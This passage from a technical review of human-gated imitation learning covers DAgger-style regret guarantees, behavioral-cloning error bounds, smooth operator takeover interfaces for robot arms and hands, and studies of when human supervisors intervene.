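where δ is the share of training steps on which the gate chooses the expert, and ε is the policy's average loss on those steps. The term pT covers all the small errors that the gate lets through. The term δεT² is there because the expert was in control in the labeled states, so the policy is in the same position as in behavioral cloning. One mistake in those states can lead to many others.

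In a 100-step task with ε = 0.001, if the gate allows errors up to p = 0.002 and gives the expert 5% of the steps, the extra cost is at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 10 for behavioral cloning. Raising p lets more errors through but reduces the expert's share. If the frequency of costly errors falls off exponentially, a well-chosen p makes the whole bound grow roughly in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues checked this condition in the driving simulator and six Atari games, and it held in nearly all of them.

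The proof assumes that retraining leaves the policy unchanged wherever the expert did not correct it. Retraining a neural network can change its actions in those states too, because the same weights determine the action in every state. The proof also requires the gate to judge actions, whereas HG-DAgger's operator judges whether the car is in a safe place.

In the lane example, if each step away from the center costs 1, moving one unit further out adds two steps, one out and one back, whether the car is at offset 1 or offset 2. A gate with p below 2 would therefore take over at offset 1. Modeling an operator who waits until offset 3 requires p of at least 2, so pT is at least 2T. The guarantee is then vacuous, because 2T is more than the whole task can cost.

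Liu and colleagues also used a human expert in the driving simulator. HG-DAgger did only slightly better than behavioral cloning and worse than their own method, although it used more of the expert's actions. They conclude that people time their interventions unreliably. However, the test seems to have involved only one person. Their own algorithm also compares the expert's action with the policy's at every step, so a human expert would have to keep supplying actions even while the policy drives, much as in DAgger.

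A guarantee is also possible for a more modest objective, which counts only mistakes made outside the permitted set. If the operator is content with everything that happens inside the set, HG-DAgger measures all of the loss that matters. In a wide lane, for example, weaving out to offset 2 may be harmless. With a fixed gate, no-regret learning then limits the policy's disagreements with the operator outside the permitted set, in the states they reach while sharing control. This may be enough if the operator stays on duty after training. Otherwise, the T² term returns, because nobody is there to stop one mistake from leading to the next.

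DAgger's guarantee holds under human gating only if operators approve of what the robot is doing whenever they don't intervene, and HG-DAgger's training data cannot show whether they do. Expert Intervention Learning assumes this approval and has its own regret guarantee. RLIF and RIFT learn from the interruptions themselves and have separate analyses.

### Whether the policy settles down

DAgger's theorem has a weakness even when every state has a label, because its benchmark ε_N averages over the states from all rounds, including those that only the worst early policies visited. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that is bad at avoiding collisions but does well on average because it is good at following a lane.

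They propose a stricter measure. DAgger's proof uses static regret, which compares all the policies with one fixed alternative:

Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π Σ ℓ_i(π).

Dynamic regret compares each policy with the best one for that round's states:

Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − Σ min_π ℓ_i(π).

If average dynamic regret goes to zero, the policies become, on average, as good as the best policy in their class on the states they visit. No algorithm can guarantee this when losses change arbitrarily. In imitation learning, though, the loss changes because the policy does, and a small change in the policy often only slightly changes which states the robot visits.

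Lee and colleagues measure this with λ, which is how strongly the loss function responds when a different policy generates the states, divided by how sharply the loss curves. If λ is below 1, the best policy for the current states moves less than the learner does, so the learner can catch up. Building on a theorem by Cheng and Boots, they show that DAgger then converges to a policy that is the best in its class for the states it generates. The bound on the remaining gap after n rounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−2(1−λ)). Halving the bound takes twice as many rounds when λ = 0.5 and 32 times as many when λ = 0.9.

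Under human gating, the loss depends on the operator as well as the policy. If the operator becomes more tolerant, the best policy for the labeled states can change even if the robot behaves exactly as before, so a λ below 1 no longer ensures convergence. A policy that does converge can still perform badly if important states have no labels. In the lane example, the policy has converged, because it gets the same corrections each round and already follows them, but the car still drifts out to offset 3.

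### How bad behavioral cloning really is

The missing guarantee would matter less if behavioral cloning usually did much better than its T²ε bound. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this depends on the problem, and distinguish three regimes of covariate shift:

- **Easy:** The learner is flexible enough to reproduce the expert's policy exactly. With enough data the error goes to zero, and nothing is left to compound.
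- **Goldilocks:** The learner can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally.
- **Hard:** The learner can't match the expert, and some of the states it will reach never appear in the expert's demonstrations. In the worst case, only further help from the expert can avoid an error that grows with T².

In the Goldilocks regime, if the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of behavioral cloning is at most the smaller of CuTε and T²ε. Spencer and colleagues also show that a learner with an accurate simulator can reduce this to roughly Tε using only the original demonstrations. They suspect many real problems fall in this regime. The usual simulated benchmarks turned out to be easy enough that plain behavioral cloning did very well on them, so success on them is weak evidence about performance on harder problems.

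Human-gated learning will rarely be in the easy regime. The operator usually has information that the policy lacks, so the policy can't always match the operator, however much data it has. Corrections can move a hard problem into the Goldilocks regime by adding states that are missing from the demonstrations. In the lane example they don't, because the training data contain no examples of a car heading outward at offsets 1 and 2, which makes C infinite.

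Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make a stronger case for cloning. They analyze it with the log loss, its usual training objective. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner's set of possible policies Π includes the expert's, then n demonstrations limit the extra cost to roughly

R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total cost. T affects this only through R, which is at most T. Behavioral cloning can therefore achieve the linear growth that people had associated with DAgger, whose comparable bound is uT · log|Π| / n.

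The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. The expert and the policy behave identically until their first disagreement, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever one is in control. If the policy would disagree with the expert in one of every 100 expert runs, then one in 100 of its own runs will contain a disagreement, and each of those runs will be at most R worse than the expert's.

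This is compatible with the T²ε bound, because an error rate of ε per step can spoil up to a fraction Tε of the runs, and each spoiled run can add a loss of up to T. Foster and colleagues show that the share of spoiled runs falls as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that need not get worse with longer tasks. This requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern policies do.

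They also prove that no method, interactive or not, can improve on this rate in general, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help when the policy has separate parameters for each step, and perhaps when the policy can't match the expert. The main theorem assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which human demonstrators don't. For less consistent experts, the error falls only as 1/√n, and interaction doesn't improve that rate in general either.

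This analysis counts whole demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead, and interaction looks better. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state, and updates the policy before asking again. After N labels its extra cost is at most about

uT · log|Π| / N.

If an interactive label costs k times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, the same budget would pay for kN/T demonstrations, for which Foster and colleagues' bound is about RT · log|Π| / (kN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when k is well below R/u. For example, if the total loss on a task can reach 1,000 and recovering from a mistake adds at most 10, interactive labels are worth buying at well under 100 times the ordinary price. In four simulated locomotion tasks with trained networks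 as experts, STAGGER matched or beat behavioral cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks.

A variant called WARM-STAGGER starts with demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does, and considers only policies that agree with them. Li and Zhang prove that its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee from using only demonstrations or only interactive labels. They also construct a task where combining the two requires less labeling than using either alone.

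These theorems don't cover interventions, because the operator chooses which states to label and labels many in a row. Li and Zhang suggest that a short correction may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately, but leave that question to future work. The time the operator spends watching should count too. If the operator is in control a fifth of the time, counting the watching raises k to about 5, even if correcting the robot is no harder than demonstrating the task.

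Foster and colleagues' result is also less reassuring for robots because it requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That requirement is reasonable for button presses in a game, but a learned steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself.

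The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable, but that expert's control would make the other system unstable. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilize one of them. In a simulation built this way, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

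This particular result doesn't necessarily apply to policies that predict action chunks or generate actions with a diffusion model. But if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case. This impossibility result doesn't cover learning from a human operator's corrections, because the policy's own errors help determine which states those corrections cover. Human gating may therefore help, but the result doesn't prove that it does.

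Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also avoid the problem, and adding random noise may be a simpler way to get them than having an operator watch the robot. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* recommends adding the noise to the expert's actions as they are carried out, so that the demonstrations include small deviations and the expert's response to them. The paper proves that, if the expert can stabilize the system, this prevents exponential error without repeated rounds of expert feedback. In a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than adding noise, because the learned policy's own attempts were so poor.

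In the lane example, random nudges to the steering would push the car to offset 1 while the driver was in control, and the computer would record the driver turning back. This would fill the gap without anyone having to judge when to take over. But the nudges would have to be small enough to be safe on a real road, and they would not reveal larger mistakes that only the trained policy makes.

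## Taking control of a moving robot

HG-DAgger starts storing labels the instant the operator gains control, so it treats the operator's first commands as corrections. This is nearly accurate in an ordinary car with driver-assistance software, because the software turns the same steering wheel that the driver holds. At takeover, the wheel already matches the car's current steering angle, and the driver only has to adjust it from there. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, however, the operator had a separate set of controls. If those controls are centered when the operator takes over halfway through a swerve, the car straightens for a moment whatever the operator intends.

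A robot arm can lurch at almost every takeover if the software simply switches to the pose of the operator's controller, a small copy of the arm. Suppose the robot's elbow is bent at 90 degrees and the controller's is at 40. The software's next command will be to move the elbow 50 degrees at once, and the computer will store the resulting lurch as the right response to the state the robot was in.

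The sudden change at takeover is a worse problem for robot hands. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it a "gesture jump" in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. They worked with two robot hands of 21 joints each, which an operator controls with gloves. In each trial, the robot held a drill or a bread clip under the policy's control, and the operator took over three times. When the software switched directly to the operator's hand pose, the robot often dropped the object or let go of the drill's trigger.

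### Leader arms that follow the robot

One remedy is to keep the controller in the robot's pose all the time. A leader arm is a replica that the operator moves and the robot copies. Wu and colleagues put motors in the leader arms of RoboCopilot, so that the copying can also run the other way. While the policy is in control, the motors pull the leader along with the robot, and the operator can take hold of it already in the right position. After the takeover the robot follows the leader, and the two arms pull on each other:

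τ_L = αK_p(θ_F − θ_L) + βK_d(ω_F − ω_L)

τ_F = K_p(θ_L − θ_F) + K_d(ω_L − ω_F)

Here τ is the torque on a joint, θ its angle and ω its speed. L is the leader, F is the follower (the robot), and K_p and K_d set the stiffness and damping. The factors α and β scale down what the operator feels. If α is 0.2 and the robot's arm is pressing steadily against a table, the operator feels a fifth of the torque. The leader is stiff while the policy runs, so that it stays close to the robot, and softer under human control, so that it tires the operator less.

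Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, make the takeover itself a matter of touch. Their leader arms track the policy's commands, and copper tape on the grip detects the operator's hand. The motors then stop holding a position and only support the leader's weight. What happens next depends on the robot:

| Robot | At takeover | At release |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, a single fixed arm | The operator's commands apply at once, and the software discards the policy's pending actions | Operator control lasts another 0.5 seconds. The software discards pending actions again, and the robot holds still until the policy has a new plan |
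| R1 Pro, two arms on a wheeled base | Commands shift in a straight line from the policy's to the operator's over 2 seconds | Operator control lasts another 0.3 seconds, then the policy plans again from the corrected state |
| Two simulated robots | A key press starts a scripted controller, which makes the correction | A key press returns control, and the policy plans again |

The Franka policy executes eight actions, about 0.27 seconds' worth, before it predicts again, so a takeover will usually interrupt it partway through a chunk. The remaining actions were meant for the pose before the correction, and carrying them out after the handback could move the robot straight back toward the mistake. The leader arm's motors could likewise snap it toward an old target, so at release the software first sets the target to the arm's current position.

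The short delay at release keeps a momentary loss of grip from returning control in the middle of a correction. But the system labels frames by who has control, so at 30 frames per second, up to 15 frames at the end of a Franka intervention count as human corrections although nobody is touching the grip. These frames are probably harmless if the operator brought the arm to rest before letting go.

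On the R1 Pro, touching either grip takes over both arms, the torso, the base and the grippers together, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator repositions a gripper.

Both teams compared corrections with the same number of extra demonstrations:

| Task | Before | With extra demonstrations | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: picking up metal bars | 38.9% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
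| Wu and colleagues: four-step kitchen task | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| Ai and colleagues: hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Ai and colleagues: inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Ai and colleagues: preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Ai and colleagues: boxing books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Ai and colleagues: making popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Ai and colleagues: turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |

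On the two simulated tasks, four rounds of corrections raised success from 53.2% to 92.8% and from 39.6% to 90.0%. In both tasks, a person chose when to intervene but a scripted controller moved the robot, so no correction could begin with a poor movement by a human operator.

The gap in the bar-picking task is only two of 18 trials. The results of Ai and colleagues are much stronger, with 25 trials per condition on the real robots, and show that corrections collected through a following leader work well. Neither team collected corrections through an ordinary controller for comparison, so it is unknown how much the following leader contributed. *AutoIntervene* (2026) also keeps the leader and robot aligned by sending the policy's commands to both, but a program decides when the operator should step in.

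### Measuring motion from the moment of takeover

Motors can move a leader arm into position, but a sensor glove has no way to move the operator's fingers. The usual alternative is to ignore where the operator's hand is and use only how far it has moved since the takeover:

command = robot's pose at takeover + (operator's pose now − operator's pose at takeover).

At the takeover, the term in brackets is zero, so the robot stays where it is until the operator moves. *RaC* (2025) applies the idea to a virtual-reality controller, which guides the robot while the operator holds down a side button. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies it to a glove, with a foot pedal to switch control. In *EgoWild2Dex*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a version of it to collect ten short recoveries on a box-opening task. Success rose from 70% to 90%, but with ten trials per policy,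 that is a difference of only two successes.

A gripper whose only commands are "open" and "close" needs its own rule, because a controller that starts on "open" would make the robot drop whatever it is holding. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), each takeover therefore starts with the gripper command already in effect.

The formula removes most of the jump but leaves an offset. If the operator's hand was more open than the robot's at the takeover, it stays more open, and the operator's thumb and finger are still apart when the robot's have met. Li and colleagues' full-takeover mode deals with this by matching fingertip movements instead of joint angles. At every step, the software looks for a hand pose in which the robot's fingertips have moved as far, relative to the wrist, as the operator's have. It also pulls the robot's thumb and finger together when the operator pinches, keeps the fingers from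 colliding, and penalizes large changes between steps.

With the bread clip, this reduced the average jump in the joint commands by 99.8% compared with direct switching, while the simple formula reduced it by about 86%. With the drill, where the operator's closed hand was already closer to the robot's, the reduction was 99.0%. The robot kept its grip in nearly all the trials.

A second experiment began with the operator already in control, to test how well people could work after the switch. On a task of picking up and placing small parts, two operators did five trials each per method:

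| Method | Mean time | Repeated grasps in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hand pose | 52.9 s | 8 |
| Simple relative formula | 56.7 s | 9 |
| Fingertip matching | 42.8 s | 1 |

The simple formula thus makes the takeover smoother but the work afterwards slightly clumsier. Fingertip matching did better on both counts here. With fingertip matching, however, operators pulled the drill's trigger in eight of ten trials, compared with ten of ten using their direct hand pose, because the finger mapping was slightly different and they could not feel the trigger.

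Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a policy on one hour of corrections mixed with its original 20 hours of demonstrations. Corrections from full takeovers and from a shared-control mode, in which the policy keeps most of the control, both gave better average scores than an hour of new demonstrations, and shared control generally did best. They reported an average advantage of 19% for correction data across three tasks. But they did not train a policy on corrections that began with a jump, so the experiment does not show how much the smoother takeover improved what the policy learned.

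### Ramps and rollbacks

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, keep direct hand poses, so that a command means the same thing in demonstrations, corrections and the policy's own output. They deal with the mismatch before and during the switch:

1. The operator picks a moment in the last five seconds, and the robot goes back to the pose it had then.
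2. A screen shows the operator's hand pose next to the robot's, so that the operator can match it.
3. After the takeover, the hand command moves from the last one before the switch to the operator's over two seconds.

If s is the number of seconds since the takeover, the robot executes

(1 − s/2) × (last command before takeover) + (s/2) × (operator's command)

until s reaches 2. Half a second in, the command has gone only a quarter of the way to the operator's.

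The system can store either the operator's command or the one the robot executed. Zhu and colleagues store the operator's, which is closer to what the operator wanted. Li and colleagues store the executed command, which matches what the cameras recorded next. During a ramp, the executed command would still contain part of the old pose, while the operator may overcorrect, as with DAgger's coin toss. Matching the poses beforehand matters more than which command is stored, because it makes the two nearly equal.

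The rollback lets the correction start before the failure has developed, but it does not restore the objects around the robot. Zhu and colleagues skipped corrections for a task in which the hand turns a marker between its fingers, because they could not return the marker to its earlier position. On three of their other tasks (picking up a marker, removing its cap and writing with it), the policy succeeded in all 20 trials after the correction stage.

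Slow ramps from robot to human control suit hands that are holding something still. A car travelling at five meters per second would cover ten meters before a two-second ramp gave the driver full control.

### When the operator's first movements are poor

A humanoid robot combines all these difficulties, since the operator has to match a whole body. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, describes a takeover that needs two people. A supervisor pauses the policy when they expect trouble. A second person, wearing a motion-capture suit and headset, gets into roughly the robot's pose, and the supervisor then switches control to them. A filter smooths out the remaining mismatch, and the team cuts the pause from the recording.

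Even skilled operators often hesitated when they took over, pulled the hand back, or spent time getting used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows, when the task starts to progress again.

*ROVE* trained one policy in the style of HG-DAgger, copying everything the operators did. On both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, this policy did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. *ROVE*'s own method estimates which actions lead to progress and favors them. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task.

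Ai and colleagues also copied all operator actions but got very different results, reaching at least 90% on every task. The interface is a likely reason, since their operators took hold of leader arms that were already in position, but the robots, policies and tasks differed too. The most direct test would have been to remove only the adaptation stage from HG-DAgger's data, but none of *ROVE*'s comparisons does this.

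The closest thing to such a test concerns the value function. *ROVE* normally places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover makes the fumbling count as part of the recovery. With this change and other settings equal, success at the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the difference between 13 successes and 10 could easily be due to chance.

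### Separating the delays

Research on automated driving clearly defines takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) measures it from the car's request for help to the driver's first conscious input. In human-gated learning, the robot does not request help, so the natural starting point is the policy's mistake. The system does not log that mistake, and the recording shows only when control switched.

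Part of the delay before a takeover comes from the operator, who has to notice the problem and decide to act. The rest comes from the interface, and engineers can measure it. In *I3L*, the touch sensor needs three readings 16 milliseconds apart, and the robot's control loop runs 30 times a second. Including the message sent between them, these settings imply a delay of less than a tenth of a second. The R1 Pro's two-second ramp is far longer. In *HELP* (2026), the robot drops its old actions and waits in standby until the signal from the operator's headset is synchronized.

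The operator's share of the delay is harder to determine. *ValueFormer* (2026) assumes a fixed 1.5 seconds and moves its failure label that far back from the takeover. *FailPoint-X* has software choose when the operator takes over. The software picks ten random moments from a set window in each failed run, restores the simulator to each one, and has the operator start there. This separates the quality of a correction from its timing, but it requires an environment that can be restored to an earlier state.

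### Which frames to keep

The frames just before a takeover show the robot getting into trouble, but they contain no human action to copy. Ai and colleagues label the last 15 frames (half a second) separately and leave them out of HG-DAgger training. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a driving model, uses the last second before a takeover only to teach the model to put warnings into words.

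Frames just after the takeover do have human actions, but some are clumsy, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* discards the first few chunks. This removes the frames closest to the failure. In the example of the car that drifts out to offset 3, the first step of the intervention supplies the only label for a car heading outward. Without it, the training data would show how to continue a return to the center but not how to begin one. A following leader or a rollback makes the first frames worth keeping, so they don't need to be discarded. Where operators need seconds to adapt, as on *ROVE*'s humanoid, training the policy to copy those seconds is probably worse than discarding them.

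Action chunks can extend past the end of an intervention. Ai and colleagues require only that a chunk for their diffusion policies start under operator control, so a 16-action chunk that starts on the operator's last frame contains 15 actions from the policy. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would reject that chunk.

Even a cleanly recorded takeover may not be a correction. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), reviewers watched video of drivers switching off assistance systems and separated interventions during steady driving from turns, lane changes and stops at traffic signals. They kept 6,206 takeovers. A log that records only who had control would not distinguish a routine turn from a correction.

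## What prompts an operator to take over

A control log records when an operator took over but not why. Researchers who simulate operators often assume that the person compares what the robot is about to do with what it should do, and steps in at once if the difference is large enough. The simulated operators in RLIF work this way, and the probit model in Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE also takes into account the action the person would have chosen. HG-DAgger's permitted set is similar in that it depends only on the current state.

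Researchers call such a gate Markovian, meaning it ignores everything that happened earlier. If a robot arm is hovering above a can, a Markovian gate must treat it the same way whether it has just arrived or has been there for ten seconds. A person would probably be content to watch the arm arrive but lose patience after ten seconds of hovering.

### Takeovers follow lost progress

The *Q-OIL* study tested this assumption. Its eight participants already knew how to operate robots remotely, and each supervised all three tasks while the simulated arm learned by reinforcement learning. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

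The team trained a reference policy for each task and estimated its state values, V*, and action values, Q*. The robot earns a reward only when it succeeds, and each step it takes reduces that reward by 1%. A state's value is therefore roughly 0.99^d, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would need to finish the task. With 50 steps to go, the value is about 0.605.

The team then compared two measures at the moments when people intervened and at other times:

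action quality = Q*(s, a) / Q*(s, a*)

progress = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Here, a is the robot's action, a* is the reference policy's action, and k is the number of steps to look back. Action quality was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. Progress distinguished the two cases much better, and was lower before takeovers for all eight participants. The value had often leveled off or dropped before the person stepped in.

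Part of this contrast comes from how Q* is calculated. The calculation has the reference policy act from the next step on, so a single action that wastes two steps lowers the ratio only to about 0.98. Several such actions in a row add up to a noticeable delay. People may still be reacting to bad actions, but to a run of them rather than to any single one.

The instructions given to participants may also partly explain the link between interventions and progress. *Q-OIL* describes the participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the team had told them to do this, the experiment would have found some link anyway.

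### A gate based on progress

The team turned the finding into a simple formula for the probability of an intervention at step t:

g = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and g = β otherwise.

They tried many combinations of k and δ and kept the one that best predicted the human interventions. The same settings apply to every person and task: k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Suppose an arm is carrying a can and has 50 steps to go. Here are three things that could happen over the next nine steps:

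| What happens | Steps left | New value | Change | Probability of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm makes normal progress | 41 | 0.662 | +0.057 | 0.377 |
| The arm stands still | 50 | 0.605 | 0 | 0.377 |
| The arm drops the can | 85 | 0.426 | −0.179 | 0.599 |

*Q-OIL* presents this as a model of stalled progress, but because δ is negative, an arm that stands still counts as making enough progress. In this example, only a setback of about 30 steps or more raises the probability. Early in a long task, with more than about 184 steps to go, no setback can raise it, because the value is already below 0.158 and can't fall far enough.

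The two probabilities, α and β, also look too high to be literal rates, since people intervened at only about 8% of steps in the test data and had control for only about 20% of the whole study. It is safer to conclude only that a setback makes an intervention about 1.6 times as likely. Rates also differ between settings. When Korkmaz and Bıyık let people intervene on a real robot as often as they liked, people did so about 30–40% of the time.

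The progress-based gate predicted interventions better than the alternatives, though still not very well:

| Gate | Share of human interventions it predicted | Share of its predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 60.6% | 17.5% |
| Action quality | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

More than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. Even these scores may overstate its performance, because *Q-OIL* uses "held-out" both for the data used to set the parameters and for the data used to test them.

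The team also checked whether simulated operators lead to the same conclusions about algorithms as real ones. Four people supervised the training of six algorithms, including HG-DAgger and two versions of the team's own method, on two of the tasks. The team then repeated the training with three simulated gates and ranked the algorithms by final success rate each time. Only the progress-based gate reproduced the human ranking exactly (rank correlation 1.0). The gate based on action quality, for instance, was too favorable to HG-DAgger.

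Two of the six algorithms failed to learn with real operators in the time allowed, so their order in the human ranking may be mostly chance. Swapping two adjacent algorithms in that ranking would lower the correlation to 0.94, still close agreement. The progress-based gate is probably the better stand-in for people when comparing algorithms on tasks like these, though it predicts individual interventions poorly.

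### Corrections that follow another plan

People do not seem to take over only to replace bad actions with good ones, since their own actions scored higher than the robot's in only about 52% to 70% of corrections. *Q-OIL* also estimated how many steps the task would take after each action, relative to the best possible action. The average was 3.16 times as many for corrections and 1.91 times as many for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

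These scores depend on a reference policy that has its own way of doing each task. Operators' corrections often differed from what the robot's policy did by the end of training, although people and the policy both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. The team attributes this to differences in strategy, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A learned value function tends to be most reliable in the states its own policy visits, so it may undervalue a different plan that would work just as well. For example, the score could fall when an operator backs the gripper away to try another grasp.

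The study was also small, and the robot started from the same pose with the same goal every time. The results may not apply to other robots, whose operators may look for other signs of trouble.

### Judging where the robot is heading

With a moving vehicle, people seem to look ahead more than back. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, assume that supervisors mentally simulate where a robot is going. If V_H(x) is a supervisor's own estimate of how safe state x is, the supervisor intervenes when

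V_H(x) + w ≤ μ,

where μ is a personal safety margin and w is random noise. This gate is Markovian, but the state includes the vehicle's heading, so a person can see a collision coming.

Participants watched simulated vehicles drive toward obstacles and chose when to step in. Of 440 interventions, 397 came while the vehicle could still have turned away in time. HG-DAgger would treat the states where these interventions occurred as outside the permitted set, although the policy might have handled them.

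In a second test, participants supervised a team of vehicles that failed to detect an obstacle on 20% of approaches. Participants could remove any obstacle they thought a vehicle had missed. They made an average of 12.5 unnecessary interventions per trial when the vehicles turned at the last safe moment. The average fell to 7.3 when the vehicles turned at the point where that person tended to intervene, and to 4.7 when the vehicles stayed well away from every obstacle. The difference between 7.3 and 4.7 was not statistically significant, so turning early may matter more than matching each person's expectations.

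### Waiting for the robot to recover

People who know a robot well may wait longer before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, which they could do once by giving the robot a new waypoint.

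Novices stepped in earlier than people with intermediate or extensive experience, typically because the robot had stopped or was stuck near a wall. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10–20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced operator who stepped in said afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. Novices' help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored beyond what it covered alone. Help from intermediate and experienced operators did, although in one scenario the robot did better without any human help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8), while intermediate participants rated theirs at 4.2.

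Only five participants had extensive experience, and the statistical tests treated each person's four interventions as independent. The limit of one intervention per scenario also gave people a reason to hold off on using it. Still, a gate with a fixed nine-step window can't describe operators whose waiting time depends on what they know about the robot.

### Competence and readable motion

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how often the robot would succeed without help. Sixty people watched a robot arm try to put colored shapes into matching holes 64 times and could push the arm at any point to correct it. For half of them, the robot would have succeeded by itself on 75% of attempts, and for the other half on 25%.

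The robot moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that people could tell early which hole the robot was aiming for. Illegible motion first headed toward the wrong holes.

| | Competent robot (75%) | Weak robot (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Average time to correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
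| Needed corrections that people did not make | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the weak one, and more often when it didn't need correcting. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but waited to correct the weak one until it was clearly about to fail. With legible motion, the competent robot had an average of 16% of its path left when people corrected it, compared with 4% for the weak one. The timing difference did not appear with illegible motion, perhaps because people couldn't tell early enough whether the robot was going wrong. Legible motion did not make people significantly better at judging when a correction was necessary.

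The published rates imply that nearly a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were unnecessary, compared with about 1% for the weak robot. If people made those corrections early, that would explain some of the difference in timing. The study also had only ten people in each combination of competence and motion.

### Trust and risk

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to trust a competent robot and give it more time. Research on driving supports that expectation. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier studies that link higher trust in automated cars to slower takeovers, and sometimes to no takeover. In its own experiment, most drivers did not intervene when the car made an evasive maneuver. The researchers interpret this as trust, but they did not measure trust with a questionnaire. Drivers may also do nothing because the car is already avoiding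 the hazard.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) builds the same expectation into its theory. In simplified form, a person overrides the robot when the expected benefit exceeds H/p, where H is the burden of taking over and p is the person's tendency to override. If H is 2, an alert operator with p = 0.8 steps in when the expected benefit exceeds 2.5, while a tired or trusting one with p = 0.4 waits until it exceeds 5. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated p on real operators.

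Trust matters most when a mistake would be expensive, as Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found with a robot that clears a table. For each object, people decided whether to let the robot pick it up or to step in. The model gives the probability of letting the robot continue as

S(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure),

where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which depends on trust. The r terms are the points for each outcome, with zero points for stepping in, and S is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

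For a wine glass, success earns 3 points and failure costs 9. If b is 0.75, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and the person steps in half the time. If b rises to 0.9, the person steps in only 14% of the time. For a plastic bottle, success earns 1 point and failure costs nothing, so the same rise in b lowers the intervention rate only from 32% to 29%.

The robot could therefore build trust by starting with the bottles. Compared with starting with the glass, this reduced interventions on the glass by 31% in an online experiment with 201 people and by 71% in a real-robot experiment with 20 people. The robot never failed in either experiment, so none of the interventions were needed. Chen and colleagues measured whether people intervened but did not measure how long they waited before doing so.

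That distinction may partly reconcile these results with those of Wang and colleagues. Trust could make people less likely to step in before anything has gone wrong, while high expectations could make them react faster once something looks wrong. Physical effort is another possible explanation. People with the weak robot had to push the arm on about two-thirds of attempts, and may have waited until they were sure that pushing was worth the effort.

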